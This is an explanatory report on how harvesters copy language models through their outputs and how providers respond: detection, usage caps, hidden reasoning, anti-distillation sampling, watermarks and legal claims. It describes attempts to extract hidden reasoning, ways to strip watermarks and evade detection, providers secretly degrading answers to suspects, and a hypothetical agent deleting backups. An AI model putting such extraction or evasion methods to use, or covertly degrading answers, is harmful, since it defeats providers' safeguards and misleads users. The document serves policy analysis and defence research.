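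Liu and colleagues recommend limits on how long providers keep this data and who can see it, but detection works better with long records. Khilar's simplest thresholds use the previous eight weeks of records, and slow campaigns take longer to notice. Anthropic argues, in a discussion of biological research, that it needs to retain data to identify misuse. It also says that some of the groups it investigated had abused arrangements under which it does not keep a customer's data. Hospitals and law firms may have good reasons to want those arrangements, so removing them would penalise honest customers for the harvesters' behaviour.

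Monitoring can also expose people who never chose to use the provider's product. Anthropic describes an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company who thought they were using Kimi. Moonshot forwarded the engineer's requests to Claude, including internal code and working login details for several companies. Moonshot caused that leak, but Anthropic's staff also learned what the requests contained when they investigated. Anthropic says requests forwarded by Chinese companies exposed the names, email addresses and other sensitive data of hundreds of people.

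False alarms most threaten people whose legitimate work resembles harvesting, such as researchers, software testers and companies that compare models. People who share a proxy with a harvester, perhaps because they use the same VPN, are also at risk. Anthropic can ask users to prove their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, and it bans those who fail. An innocent user can keep the account this way, but only by handing over more personal information. Even a short suspension could stop a business's product from working if it is built on an API.

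Liu and colleagues recommend a clear way to appeal and human review before any punishment. Auditors need more protection, because they may have to send thousands of repetitive prompts to the public chat page. A provider could register the auditors' accounts in advance to avoid banning them, but it would then know which answers the auditors would examine.

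## How can a provider limit access and hide the most valuable output?

A provider can limit how many answers each account collects and hide the model's reasoning. Neither measure changes the final answer a customer reads. Usage caps and identity checks apply to everyone, so they slow undetected scrapers but also inconvenience honest customers.

### What determines the size of a harvest

If a harvester sends its own prompts, the most it can collect is

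harvest = accounts × daily cap × account lifetime

The cap is the number of exchanges the provider allows each account per day, and the lifetime is the number of days before the provider closes the account. The accounts include any the harvester opens to replace banned ones.

If the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February report had each sent 67 prompts a day for ten days, they would have roughly matched the total it reported. The table shows what happens when one or two of the numbers change.

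| | Accounts | Daily cap | Lifetime | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24,000 | 67 | 10 days | 16.1 million |
| Lower cap | 24,000 | 33 | 10 days | 7.9 million |
| Faster bans | 24,000 | 67 | 1 day | 1.6 million |
| Faster bans, more accounts | 240,000 | 67 | 1 day | 16.1 million |

In the last row, the harvester has cancelled the effect of faster bans by opening ten times as many accounts. Whether it would do this depends on the price of an account. At $1 each, 240,000 accounts cost $240,000, about a tenth of the $2.3 million that the exchanges might cost at list prices. If an identity check raised the price to $20, the accounts would cost $4.8 million, twice as much as the exchanges. If accounts lasted ten days, the same check would add less than $500,000. These account prices are illustrative, but they show why identity checks and fast bans work much better together than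 separately.

Anthropic closed some accounts less than two hours after they began trying to extract reasoning, according to 许's report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on a Chinese financial news site. However, a program can easily send 67 prompts in two hours. If the cap is daily, closing an account that quickly may protect no more output than closing it at the end of the day. The provider would also need an hourly limit, at least for new accounts.

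The formula does not cover conversations that a browser extension copies from real customers. Those accounts are genuine, and the provider has no reason to close them.

### Who pays for each limit?

A lower cap makes a harvester open more accounts, but it also interrupts the provider's heaviest legitimate users. It has no effect on a campaign that already sends only a few prompts per account. A provider can limit the damage to honest customers by tightening the cap only for suspicious accounts, but it then depends on detection again. 许 reports that Anthropic tightens the cap for accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning.

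Bot checks make automated sessions on a chat page slower and less reliable, and the harvester may have to pay people to log in or solve puzzles. Ordinary users lose time to the same puzzles, and the checks can shut out people who use assistive software and auditors who need to test the public page. Bot checks do little to stop harvesting through APIs, which probably accounts for most of the documented volume.

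Identity and payment checks make each account more expensive for a harvester, who has to obtain convincing documents or cards. In February, Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for education, security research and startup accounts. A student or a new company may therefore wait longer for access and have to provide more personal information.

Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for resellers, meaning companies that let third parties connect directly to its models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Companies that only build the models into a feature of their own app are exempt. The requirement could remove some large suppliers of accounts but also delay honest aggregators. A reseller that already uses false names is unlikely to apply.

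Regional blocks have been less successful at raising costs, since resellers in China sell access to Claude for less than the official price. Anthropic's block keeps out honest Chinese customers and may inconvenience travellers. It also leads ordinary programmers to use the resellers, where their requests help to hide those of a harvester.

A banned harvester loses the account and any remaining subscription or credit. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. It can act against a group of linked accounts at once, which makes it harder for a harvester to shift work to the surviving accounts. But if the provider links an innocent customer to the group by mistake, that customer loses access too.

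Higher prices are a blunt way to discourage harvesting. Doubling API prices would add about $2.3 million to the cost of a harvest the size of the one in Anthropic's February report. A company that spends hundreds of millions on training could afford that more easily than a small business could afford a doubled bill. Anthropic now also charges for failed attempts to extract reasoning, which affects harvesters much more than other customers.

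### Why hide the reasoning?

A reasoning trace contains guesses that the model rejected and checks that it ran, which the final answer usually leaves out. Suppose a model is fixing a program that crashes on an empty list. The trace might include a guess that the input file was at fault, a test that ruled this out, and the discovery of a loop that only worked if the list had at least one item. A summary might include only that the model found and corrected a faulty loop. A student model trained on the summary mostly learns what this particular fault was, without the full trace's example of how to search for one.

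OpenAI shows users only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic's API may return a summary or no readable reasoning, and Anthropic bills the customer the same amount either way. The API also returns the full reasoning encrypted in a "thinking block". The customer can't read this block, but their program sends it back with the next message so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

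Anthropic tested how much protection a provider gains by showing summaries instead of full traces. 许 reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. How much this gap matters depends on the student's score before training. A student that started at 70% would have gained very little from the summaries, but one that started at 40% would have gained almost four-fifths as much as it would from the full traces.

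OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar experiment. OpenAI had one of its strongest models do programming and defensive security work, then trained two copies of the same student, one on summaries and one on full traces, and gave both some reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 reports their scores on two cybersecurity tests. The "large" limit let a student use about 520,000 tokens of reasoning, and the "small" one about 16,000.

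| Test | Stage and reasoning limit | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, large | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After, large | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After, small | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before, large | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After, large | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Training on full traces helped when the student was allowed to reason at length. Under the small limit, the student trained on summaries did better, perhaps because the one trained on full traces had learned to reason for longer than the limit allowed.

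Reinforcement learning also made up for much of what the summaries left out. On SEC-bench Pro, it raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%, well above that of the student trained on full traces without reinforcement learning. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences look effective immediately after distillation but fail once the student is trained further. Hiding traces therefore protects less against a company that can afford to continue training its student than against one that can only copy.

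Nor does hidden reasoning always stay hidden, since outsiders have at times recovered some of it, as OpenAI disclosed in September.

Providers have since strengthened their defences. OpenAI had six AI models try to extract its models' reasoning, using only information available to an outside customer. They obtained reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, but in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

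At a success rate of 0.2%, a million attempts would still give a harvester 2,000 traces, if the rate held, and *s1* needed only 1,000 to improve its student. But a million attempts would be easy to detect. The lack of a false positive rate is a more serious gap in OpenAI's evidence, as 日本時事新聞 points out. A model that refused every request to explain itself would also score close to zero on this test, but it would frustrate users.

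### What Anthropic did in October

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. The data is Claude's reasoning, and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

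The figure does not show that visible answers have become harder to collect. A harvester who gave up on the reasoning but kept saving Claude's code and explanations, or transcripts of the commands Claude ran, would still count towards the reduction. Those transcripts are good training data for coding agents.

Anthropic calls its evidence early. 日本時事新聞 says the figure covers Anthropic's own platform, so it may leave out the cloud platforms that resell Claude. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects, so if some harvesters found a method it can't see, the measured total would fall while they kept collecting reasoning.

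Even a real 99% reduction could leave enough data for a small project. A harvester that previously extracted ten billion reasoning tokens would still get 100 million, or 20,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each. That is far less than DeepSeek used to train its student models on R1's answers, but 20 times as many traces as *s1* used. Lambert warns on Interconnects that quantity is a crude measure of impact, which also applies to reductions.

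**Preserved thinking.** When a customer's program sends back a thinking block, Anthropic now checks that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced it. If they differ, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the API drop the block instead, in which case Claude answers without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that editing a conversation has legitimate uses but is also common in large harvesting campaigns.

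Anthropic first applied the rule to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because it had found the most abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the rule covers every API account. On these and some other recent models, a thinking block works only for the account that created it, or one linked to it. This protects private information if somebody leaks a conversation. It also makes a ban more disruptive, because the harvester can't easily continue its saved conversations from a new account.

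Some developers have to change their programs. For example, a coding assistant on a long task may replace old messages with a summary to save space, which now breaks the match. Other programs insert reminders into earlier messages or change the available tools partway through. Anthropic provides its own ways to shorten conversations and change tools without losing the recent reasoning. A developer who drops the blocks may pay for significantly more output, because Claude has to redo its reasoning. People who use Claude's chat site or Claude Code don't have to change anything.

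OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2. 日本時事新聞 reports that dropping the reasoning can increase costs and waiting times and sometimes makes answers worse.

Anthropic also uses a two-stage classifier to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says its false positive rate is below 0.1% and considers the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to make biological weapons, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*.

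At a rate just under 0.1%, the provider wrongly blocks nearly one in every 1,000 legitimate requests. If mistakes occurred at random at a rate of 0.1%, an AI agent that made 500 requests during a long task would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) of being interrupted at least once. In practice, the mistakes probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles extraction, such as teachers who ask for detailed working, while most customers never encounter one.

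Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its safeguards block, provided the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. Repeated attempts cost a harvester money even when they fail. Honest customers also pay for mistakenly blocked requests. At 14 cents per exchange, a business that sends a million legitimate requests would pay at most $140 for about 1,000 mistakes. The interruptions would probably bother it more than the charge, but a refund for proven mistakes would be fairer and cost Anthropic little.

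Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to harvesting. 许 reports that turning harvesters away has cost Anthropic meaningful revenue on trillions of tokens. At Fable 5.2's list prices, a trillion tokens would bring in $8 million as input or $40 million as output; cheaper models would earn less. Harvesters are paying customers, so a provider has a financial reason to leave them alone, at least until a competing model trained on its answers takes other customers away.

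### What users lose when reasoning is hidden

Developers who run AI agents want to know why an agent took an action, especially a harmful one. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, so hiding it lets a faulty process run for longer. For example, an agent told to tidy a folder might conclude in its reasoning that the backups are duplicates, then delete them. Someone who reads the reasoning in time can stop the agent, but a summary such as "reviewing files" gives no warning.

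O'Shei concedes that the visible reasoning is not completely reliable. A developer can also limit what an agent can delete, and should do so whether or not the reasoning is visible. These are reasons to have other safeguards too, but they don't make the visible reasoning useless.

A record of the reasoning also matters after something goes wrong. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, patrick (2026) describes opening Claude Code's log files to inspect its reasoning and finding a 600-character encrypted signature with no text. The program could display a summary, but access to the full reasoning required an enterprise agreement. A company can still log what it asked and what the agent did, but it can't independently show an auditor the reasoning that connected the two.

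Customers also can't check the number of hidden reasoning tokens on their bills or judge whether the model spent them usefully.

When a provider hides reasoning traces, researchers can no longer compare a commercial model's reasoning with its answer. The study of how models decide to refuse, for example, relied on models that anyone can download and run, and its findings may not apply to the hidden reasoning in ChatGPT or Claude. Providers could give approved researchers access to full traces, much as Anthropic does for some enterprise customers, but each provider would then choose who can examine its models.

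### Do harvesters move to the least protected provider?

Some harvesters already use several providers, so they can switch quickly if one makes harvesting too expensive. 许 reports that Anthropic wants other developers and platforms to build similar defences because harvesters can otherwise turn to less protected models.

A harvester is more likely to choose the cheapest source that is good enough for the skill it wants than the least protected provider, since bad answers are of little use even if they are free. Yang and colleagues found that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher, so the harvester has plenty of sources to choose from.

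Some of the fall in reasoning extracted from Claude could therefore be due to harvesting that moved elsewhere, but no published figures show how much. To find out, providers would have to compare their records from before and after October. They already share some evidence, and eSecurity Planet reports that the US agencies recommend sharing intelligence across providers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI also wants its partners to agree on common standards for enforcement. Common standards would leave harvesters with fewer providers to use, but they might do the same to customers whom one provider had wrongly banned.

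Some harvesters may switch to models with public weights, such as GLM-4.7, the main teacher that Raoof and colleagues used. No provider can cap the use of these models or hide their reasoning, and many licences permit training on the answers. Anthropic would succeed if a rival stopped copying Claude and used GLM-4.7 instead, even if the rival's next model was just as good.

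## Can answers be altered or marked so that copying fails or shows?

A provider can make its model's answers worse as training data, so that a student model learns less from them. Researchers call this anti-distillation, and it doesn't necessarily leave any trace of where the answers came from. A provider can also mark the answers so that a test can later recognise a student trained on them, though the student still learns from marked answers.

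Both approaches have worked in their inventors' own experiments. Tests by other researchers have been less encouraging.

### Making answers harder to learn from

A model can usually continue a sentence in several reasonable ways. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, propose favouring the continuations that would do a student most harm. The provider doesn't know which student a harvester will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. Each possible next token then gets a new score:

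new score = log p(token) / τ + λ × Δ(token)

Here p(token) is the teacher's usual probability, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. Δ is an estimate of how much worse the proxy would do at a chosen task, such as arithmetic, after training on that token. The provider converts the scores back into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

Training the proxy on every possible token would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead make a second copy of the proxy and move its weights a small distance, ε, in the direction that makes it worse at the task. They then compare the two copies:

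Δ(token) = [log p(token | worse proxy) − log p(token | proxy)] / ε

If the worse copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token tends to push the proxy in the same harmful direction. Suppose the teacher gives "so" 60% and "thus" 40%, with τ = 1, and λ × Δ is 0 for "so" and 0.8 for "thus". The weights become 0.60 and 0.40 × e^0.8 = 0.89, which raises the probability of "thus" to 60%. A trace contains thousands of such changes, and a reader wouldn't notice any single one.

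In the original experiments, the teacher could keep 70% accuracy while its traces left a student worse than before training. Raising the temperature alone did this only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. Even 70% is a serious loss, though. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* measured the same 7-billion-parameter teacher at 88.76% on school arithmetic without a defence, so a fall to 70% means nearly three times as many wrong answers. It also found that the altered text was often unnatural or incoherent. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that tests of such defences should therefore measure how readable the reasoning is as well as whether the final answer is right.

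The original result also assumes a harvester who makes little effort. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that a slightly more careful harvester recovered much of the student's lost accuracy, and that one with more queries recovered nearly all of it at the defence's weaker settings. They point out that worse answers also make honest customers ask again, so the provider can't assume that only harvesters repeat questions. Javaheri and colleagues found that further training largely removed the damage unless the defence was strong enough to ruin the teacher. Even their weakest setting cut the teacher's accuracy by a tenth, which they thought was too much for a commercial product.

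Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher by retraining only its last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. The training rewards correct answers and, within the reasoning, tokens that a proxy student would not predict. The defended teacher scored 1.5 points higher on GSM8K and 2.4 lower on a science test. One small student lost 12.9 points on GSM8K, and another lost 39.0 on a test of common sense. It is unclear what these losses are measured against, because the paper describes the comparison students as trained on an undefended teacher in one place and as untrained in another.

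Users can see some of the changes. In a typical example from Li and colleagues, the reasoning was coherent but full of doubts and redundant checks. In a rare failure, the reasoning mixed languages and made no sense, but ended with the right answer. The strength of the changes is also hard to set. At slightly more than three times the default, the accuracy of both the teacher and student models fell almost to zero.

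Trace rewriting leaves the teacher unchanged and has a second model rewrite its reasoning. The researchers had a model propose rewriting instructions and kept the ones that did the most damage to proxy students. The best instructions cut a student's accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy on MATH rose by about 22% because the second model, the much larger gpt-oss-120b, corrected the teacher's mistakes. A provider can't expect the same improvement for its best model, since it has no better model to correct it. It would also have to pay for each trace twice and could no longer stream the reasoning as the model generates it.

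Other proposals try to reduce these drawbacks. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) varies the style of the reasoning without a proxy or a rewriting step. It relies on earlier evidence that distilled models improve largely by copying the teacher's style. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of each trace, so the harvester is less likely to notice.

Most of these methods alter the full reasoning, so a provider that already hides or summarises it gains little from them. Such a provider could spoil the final answer instead, but Javaheri and colleagues note that a researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as someone harvesting answers.

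### What "lossless" means

Diao and colleagues propose lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), which doesn't make any single answer worse. A model picks its tokens using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Normally every request gets a fresh seed. With LADS, the provider sorts prompts into topics and derives the seed from the topic and the number of times the account has asked about it. Every account's third question about fractions therefore uses the same random numbers.

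The defence is "lossless" for any one account, meaning that each possible answer has the same probability as it would without the defence and the account's answers remain independent of each other. But answers to different accounts are no longer independent. In the simplest case, where the prompt makes no difference, 100 accounts that each collect 1,000 answers all get the same 1,000. The standard bound on the gap between a student's performance on training data and on new data is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent examples. The bound would therefore be √100 = 10 times as large as for 100,000 independent answers.

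Real prompts differ, so the effect is weaker. Diao and colleagues trained three students on answers from a large Qwen model, with these results:

| Test and student | Before training | Ordinary answers | LADS answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
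| HumanEval (programming), Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of the improvement that ordinary answers gave them. The test also favoured the defence, because the teacher received each problem in ten phrasings. A harvester who sent ten different problems would collect fewer near-duplicates, and Diao and colleagues expect the defence to protect less when the prompts cover many topics.

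People with separate accounts might notice the defence when they compare answers. For example, two pupils who ask the same homework question could receive identical answers, and their teacher might suspect copying. Diao and colleagues warn that researchers who test a model from many accounts would see too little variety, and recommend giving them a separate form of access. The advantage is that the rule covers every account, so the provider doesn't have to decide who is a harvester. The rule would also reduce the variety of chats that a browser extension copies from different customers, at least where those customers ask similar questions.

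### How a student inherits a mark

A text watermark is a bias in word choice that is hard for readers to see but measurable by someone with a secret key. In a common design, the key and the last few tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the provider adds a bonus to the scores of those tokens. A bonus of 2 multiplies their combined odds by e², or about 7.4, which raises a combined probability of 25% to 71%. The bias has much less effect where only one word fits, as after "The capital of Australia is".

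A student trained on watermarked text can learn this bias. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, compare this effect to radioactive contamination. To test a suspected student, the provider collects some of its text and counts the favoured tokens. A model that never learned the bias should produce about 250 in every 1,000. If the suspect produces 300, the p-value is about 0.0002, meaning that about two in every 10,000 models without the bias would produce at least that many by chance. The p-value isn't the probability that the suspect is innocent.

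The signal can be strong even when the student was trained on little marked text. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that includes the radioactivity work, reports p-values below 0.00001 when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that students can learn a watermark but lose it after further training on normal text. Subtler watermarks took many more examples to learn.

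A positive watermark test doesn't show how the marked text reached the student model. If OpenAI had watermarked the answers that DeepSeek picked up in its web crawls, V3 might have inherited the watermark even if DeepSeek had never opened an OpenAI account. Someone could also imitate a provider's watermark in offensive text to damage the provider's reputation, as "On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models" warns.

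Other marks depend on what a model has learned. The trace-rewriting researchers planted a secret link between two phrases in 10% of the teacher's traces, then gave the student one phrase and checked whether it returned the other. With 20 questions per test, they identified one 8-billion-parameter student every time and wrongly flagged an untrained model in 2% of tests. Biased word choice never identified the same student, and in this experiment it reduced the teacher's accuracy from 88.76% to 71.15%. An older method that replaces words with synonyms identified the student every time but also flagged the untrained model every time.

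In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) mark text by adding plausible passages about something that doesn't exist. The passages look like ordinary text, so they are hard to filter out, and anyone can test for them by asking the suspect model questions. They designed the method for owners of copyrighted text, but a provider that put invented facts in its answers would mislead its own customers.

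A lineage test compares two finished models by asking them the same questions and measuring how often they agree. Because it doesn't require marked answers, it could expose a student model whose developer collected the answers before the provider began watermarking them. However, two models can also agree because both are right, or because their developers trained them on similar data.

### How the methods did in a common test

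In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a benchmark of six model-copying methods and ten defences: three query detectors, three anti-distillation methods, three marks and one lineage test. The harvester could normally send 1,000 queries. About 80% of the prompts in the main pool came from real chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the rest from collections of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions.

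Liu and colleagues compared the copying methods using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher and an 8-billion-parameter one as the student. They measured accuracy on six standard tests and how closely the student's answers resembled the teacher's.

| Method | How it works | Average accuracy | Similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Trains on the teacher's answers | 61.10% | 0.337 |
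| SODA | Adds comparisons between the student's answers and the teacher's | 61.12% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | Uses prompt templates and keeps only the core of each answer | 61.05% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Generates follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 |
| LoRD | Repeatedly ranks answers from both models | 57.41% | 0.289 |
| GAD | Trains another model to tell the two models' answers apart | 55.80% | 0.148 |

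Simple imitation matched or beat the more elaborate methods on average accuracy. More queries didn't reliably help. When Liu and colleagues raised the number from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy went from 60.70% to 60.54% and Model Leeching's fell from 61.68% to 56.30%. SeqKD's student model also became far more repetitive.

These results may reflect the student more than the methods. Liu and colleagues don't report the student's score before training, and the Llama model they used was already a capable chat model. If it could pass most of the tests before training, it had little to gain from a thousand answers.

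They tested the defences on three of the six copying methods, with Qwen models of 72 billion and 7 billion parameters. The next table shows how much each anti-distillation method changed the student's average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | −0.83 | −3.51 | +0.58 |
| DOGe | −1.07 | +0.43 | −0.20 |
| Trace rewriting | −0.34 | −0.78 | −0.59 |

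Of the nine combinations, only antidistillation sampling against QEDKS had a sizeable effect, and two slightly helped the student. Trace rewriting's effect was always below one point, compared with a cut of up to 61.3% in its inventors' experiments. But those experiments trained students on long mathematical reasoning, while this one mostly used everyday prompts. The student may also have gained little from training, which would leave the defences little to remove, but this can't be checked because the untrained student's score is again missing.

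The marks did no better. For the watermark that Sander and colleagues studied, the p-values were:

| Student | Trained on unmarked answers | Trained on marked answers |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

The test flagged the QEDKS student whether or not its training data carried the mark. Taken at face value, the first figure in that row means that a result this strong would occur by chance only once in 38 million tests. The test's assumptions are far more likely to have been wrong, for example because the student repeated phrases that happened to contain favoured tokens. A provider that tested only the suspect model would have been almost certain of a false accusation. It also needs to run the test on similar models that it knows were not trained on marked answers.

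Antidistillation fingerprinting, another mark, left no useful signal in any of the three students. GINSEW, which hides a wave-like pattern in the word probabilities, gave its clearest signal with QEDKS, but the marked student scored lower than the unmarked one with SODA. Liu and colleagues did not test the trace-rewriting research's secret phrases, which a student may retain more easily.

The lineage test, DuFFin, measured how often each model agreed with the teacher on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three copies agreed on 25%, 25% and 47%, while four supposedly unrelated models agreed on between 28% and 71%. A randomly chosen copy would score higher than a randomly chosen unrelated model only 16.7% of the time, worse than guessing. The comparison was difficult because three of the four unrelated models were also Qwen models. But the fourth, a Mistral model, still agreed with the teacher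 more often than two of the copies did.

Liu and colleagues also tested lighter and heavier automatic rewriting of marked answers before training. Both methods moved the watermark's p-value closer to that of an unmarked student, although it was already too high to count as evidence. The student's accuracy fell from 58.05% to 56.05% with the lighter method and to 48.62% with the heavier one. Removing a mark can therefore also remove some of the ability a harvester wanted to copy. The trace-rewriting researchers found the same with their secret phrases, and those phrases remained detectable.

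A thousand queries is far fewer than the millions Anthropic has reported, and a mark too faint to learn from 1,000 answers might show up after a million. The benchmark also covers only open models, none close to the current frontier. It is good evidence that published results don't carry over easily to new conditions, but it doesn't show that the defences would fail against a large campaign.

Its main advantage is breadth. According to Liu and colleagues, DistillGuard, another 2026 benchmark, compares defences that alter answers but trains the student in one fixed way, and doesn't cover marks or harvesters who adapt. *The Distillation Game* focuses on adaptation. Libon and colleagues report that its student gives more weight to the traces it can learn most from, and that the defences work much less well against this student than against one that weights all traces equally.

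### Should suspects get worse answers in secret?

The joint advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that American AI companies "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts". Anthropic may already do something similar. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, which showed that Anthropic silently adds invented tool definitions to Claude Code sessions. A student model trained on those sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist.

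Secretly altering answers has an advantage over banning accounts. A harvester who loses an account knows the provider has noticed and can switch to another. One who gets slightly worse answers may keep paying for them and then waste an expensive training run. Even the possibility of altered answers forces harvesters to check their data. The agencies say the accused companies already do this, which suggests that they take the threat seriously, but also that they may find the alterations.

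When harvesting is rare, innocent customers may account for most of the flags, and they can't object to altered answers they don't know about. A customer whose account is closed by mistake can appeal, but one who gets a subtly wrong drug dose or a payment program with a hidden fault may not notice, and will probably blame the model or themselves if they do. Researchers flagged for sending thousands of test questions might publish false results about the model's safety.

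Altered answers can hurt innocent people even when the provider correctly identifies an account as copying. For example, worse answers to Moonshot's accounts would have reached the Kimi users whose requests Moonshot reportedly forwarded to Claude. Programmers who buy cheap access through a reseller would likewise receive any altered answers sent to the reseller's account. If a rival trains a model on planted errors, its customers may receive those errors too.

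Leaving out an explanation does much less harm than inserting a mistake. But the evidence that alterations work is weak, and Libon and colleagues argue that a defence whose benefits are exaggerated can be worse than none, because it takes attention away from better ones. If a provider is sure enough that an account is copying to sabotage its answers, it should usually be sure enough to close the account or refuse its requests openly. Secret changes are easier to justify if a person has reviewed the case and the final answers stay correct.

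### Which marks survive copying from a screen?

A mark in the choice of words survives scraping because the scraper has to copy the words. Invented facts and secret phrases also survive if they appear in the displayed answer. Marks in the page's code or in invisible characters are much easier to lose, because a scraper that keeps only the visible text discards them, and a developer may remove them when cleaning the text before training. If a provider marks only the reasoning and displays a summary of it, the mark probably never reaches the screen.

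The answer also has to be long enough to hold a watermark. A reply of "408" has no word choices to bias, and a short program has few parts that can be changed without harm. Harvesters who keep only final answers remove most of a watermark, but they also discard the explanations that are most useful for training.

A provider that marks every answer doesn't need to see the copying happen to detect it. The mark would be present whether a browser extension intercepted the conversation, a reseller sold it or a user posted it on a forum. But the mark can't show which route the text took or who copied it.

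A separate key for each account could in principle reveal which accounts the text came from, but the provider would have to run one test per account. With 24,000 accounts and a threshold of 0.0002, about five would match by chance, so the provider would need a much stricter threshold. Each account would also supply far less of the student's training data than the 5% in the radioactivity experiments.

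## What does the law allow each side?

A provider has its best legal claim against a harvester who opened an account, accepted the provider's terms and then broke them. It may have no claim against someone who copied the same answers from a forum. The leading American cases are about websites, so applying them to a model's answers involves some guesswork. The companies that providers most want to stop are in China, where American judgments are hard to enforce.

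### Terms of service

In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms forbade users from extracting answers with a program or using them to develop competing models. Anthropic's consumer terms had similar rules. A provider can sue anyone who agrees to such terms and breaks them, but it first has to show that the person agreed.

hiQ Labs, which analysed workers' careers for their employers, scraped public LinkedIn profiles and paid contractors who logged in under false names to check its data. In November 2022, a federal judge in California ruled that both practices breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The judge left some of hiQ's defences for a trial, but hiQ settled the next month and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

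In January 2024, the same judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that scrapes websites for its customers. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped Facebook or Instagram while logged in, and the judge held that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out.

Someone who scrapes ChatGPT while logged in is in roughly hiQ's position, while someone who uses the logged-out page is closer to Bright Data's. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms against people who never clicked to accept them and may not have noticed the link, even if the provider wrote those terms to cover every visitor.

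A programmer who buys access from a proxy reseller may never see the provider's terms. The reseller breaks its contract with the provider, but the programmer has a contract only with the reseller. The provider could sue the programmer for inducing the reseller's breach, but would have to prove that the programmer knew about the terms. An AI company that uses a reseller because Anthropic won't sell to it would struggle to deny knowing them. If the company had the reseller open accounts on its behalf, a court might also treat the reseller as its agent and hold the company to the terms directly.

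Even a clear breach might bring the provider little money. Contract damages normally compensate for losses the claimant can prove, and harvesters pay for at least some of what they take. The provider would have to show how many customers it lost because of the copied answers, and nobody has measured that. A court order to stop using the data would probably be worth more.

### Who owns an answer?

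In the United States, probably nobody owns the copyright in a model's answer. A work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The US Copyright Office had concluded two months earlier that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result. Parts of an answer may still belong to somebody, such as a paragraph the user pasted in or a passage the model memorised from a novel, but usually not to the provider. OpenAI's terms also transfer to the user any rights that OpenAI might have in an answer. A provider therefore can't expect to win a copyright case over its model's ordinary answers.

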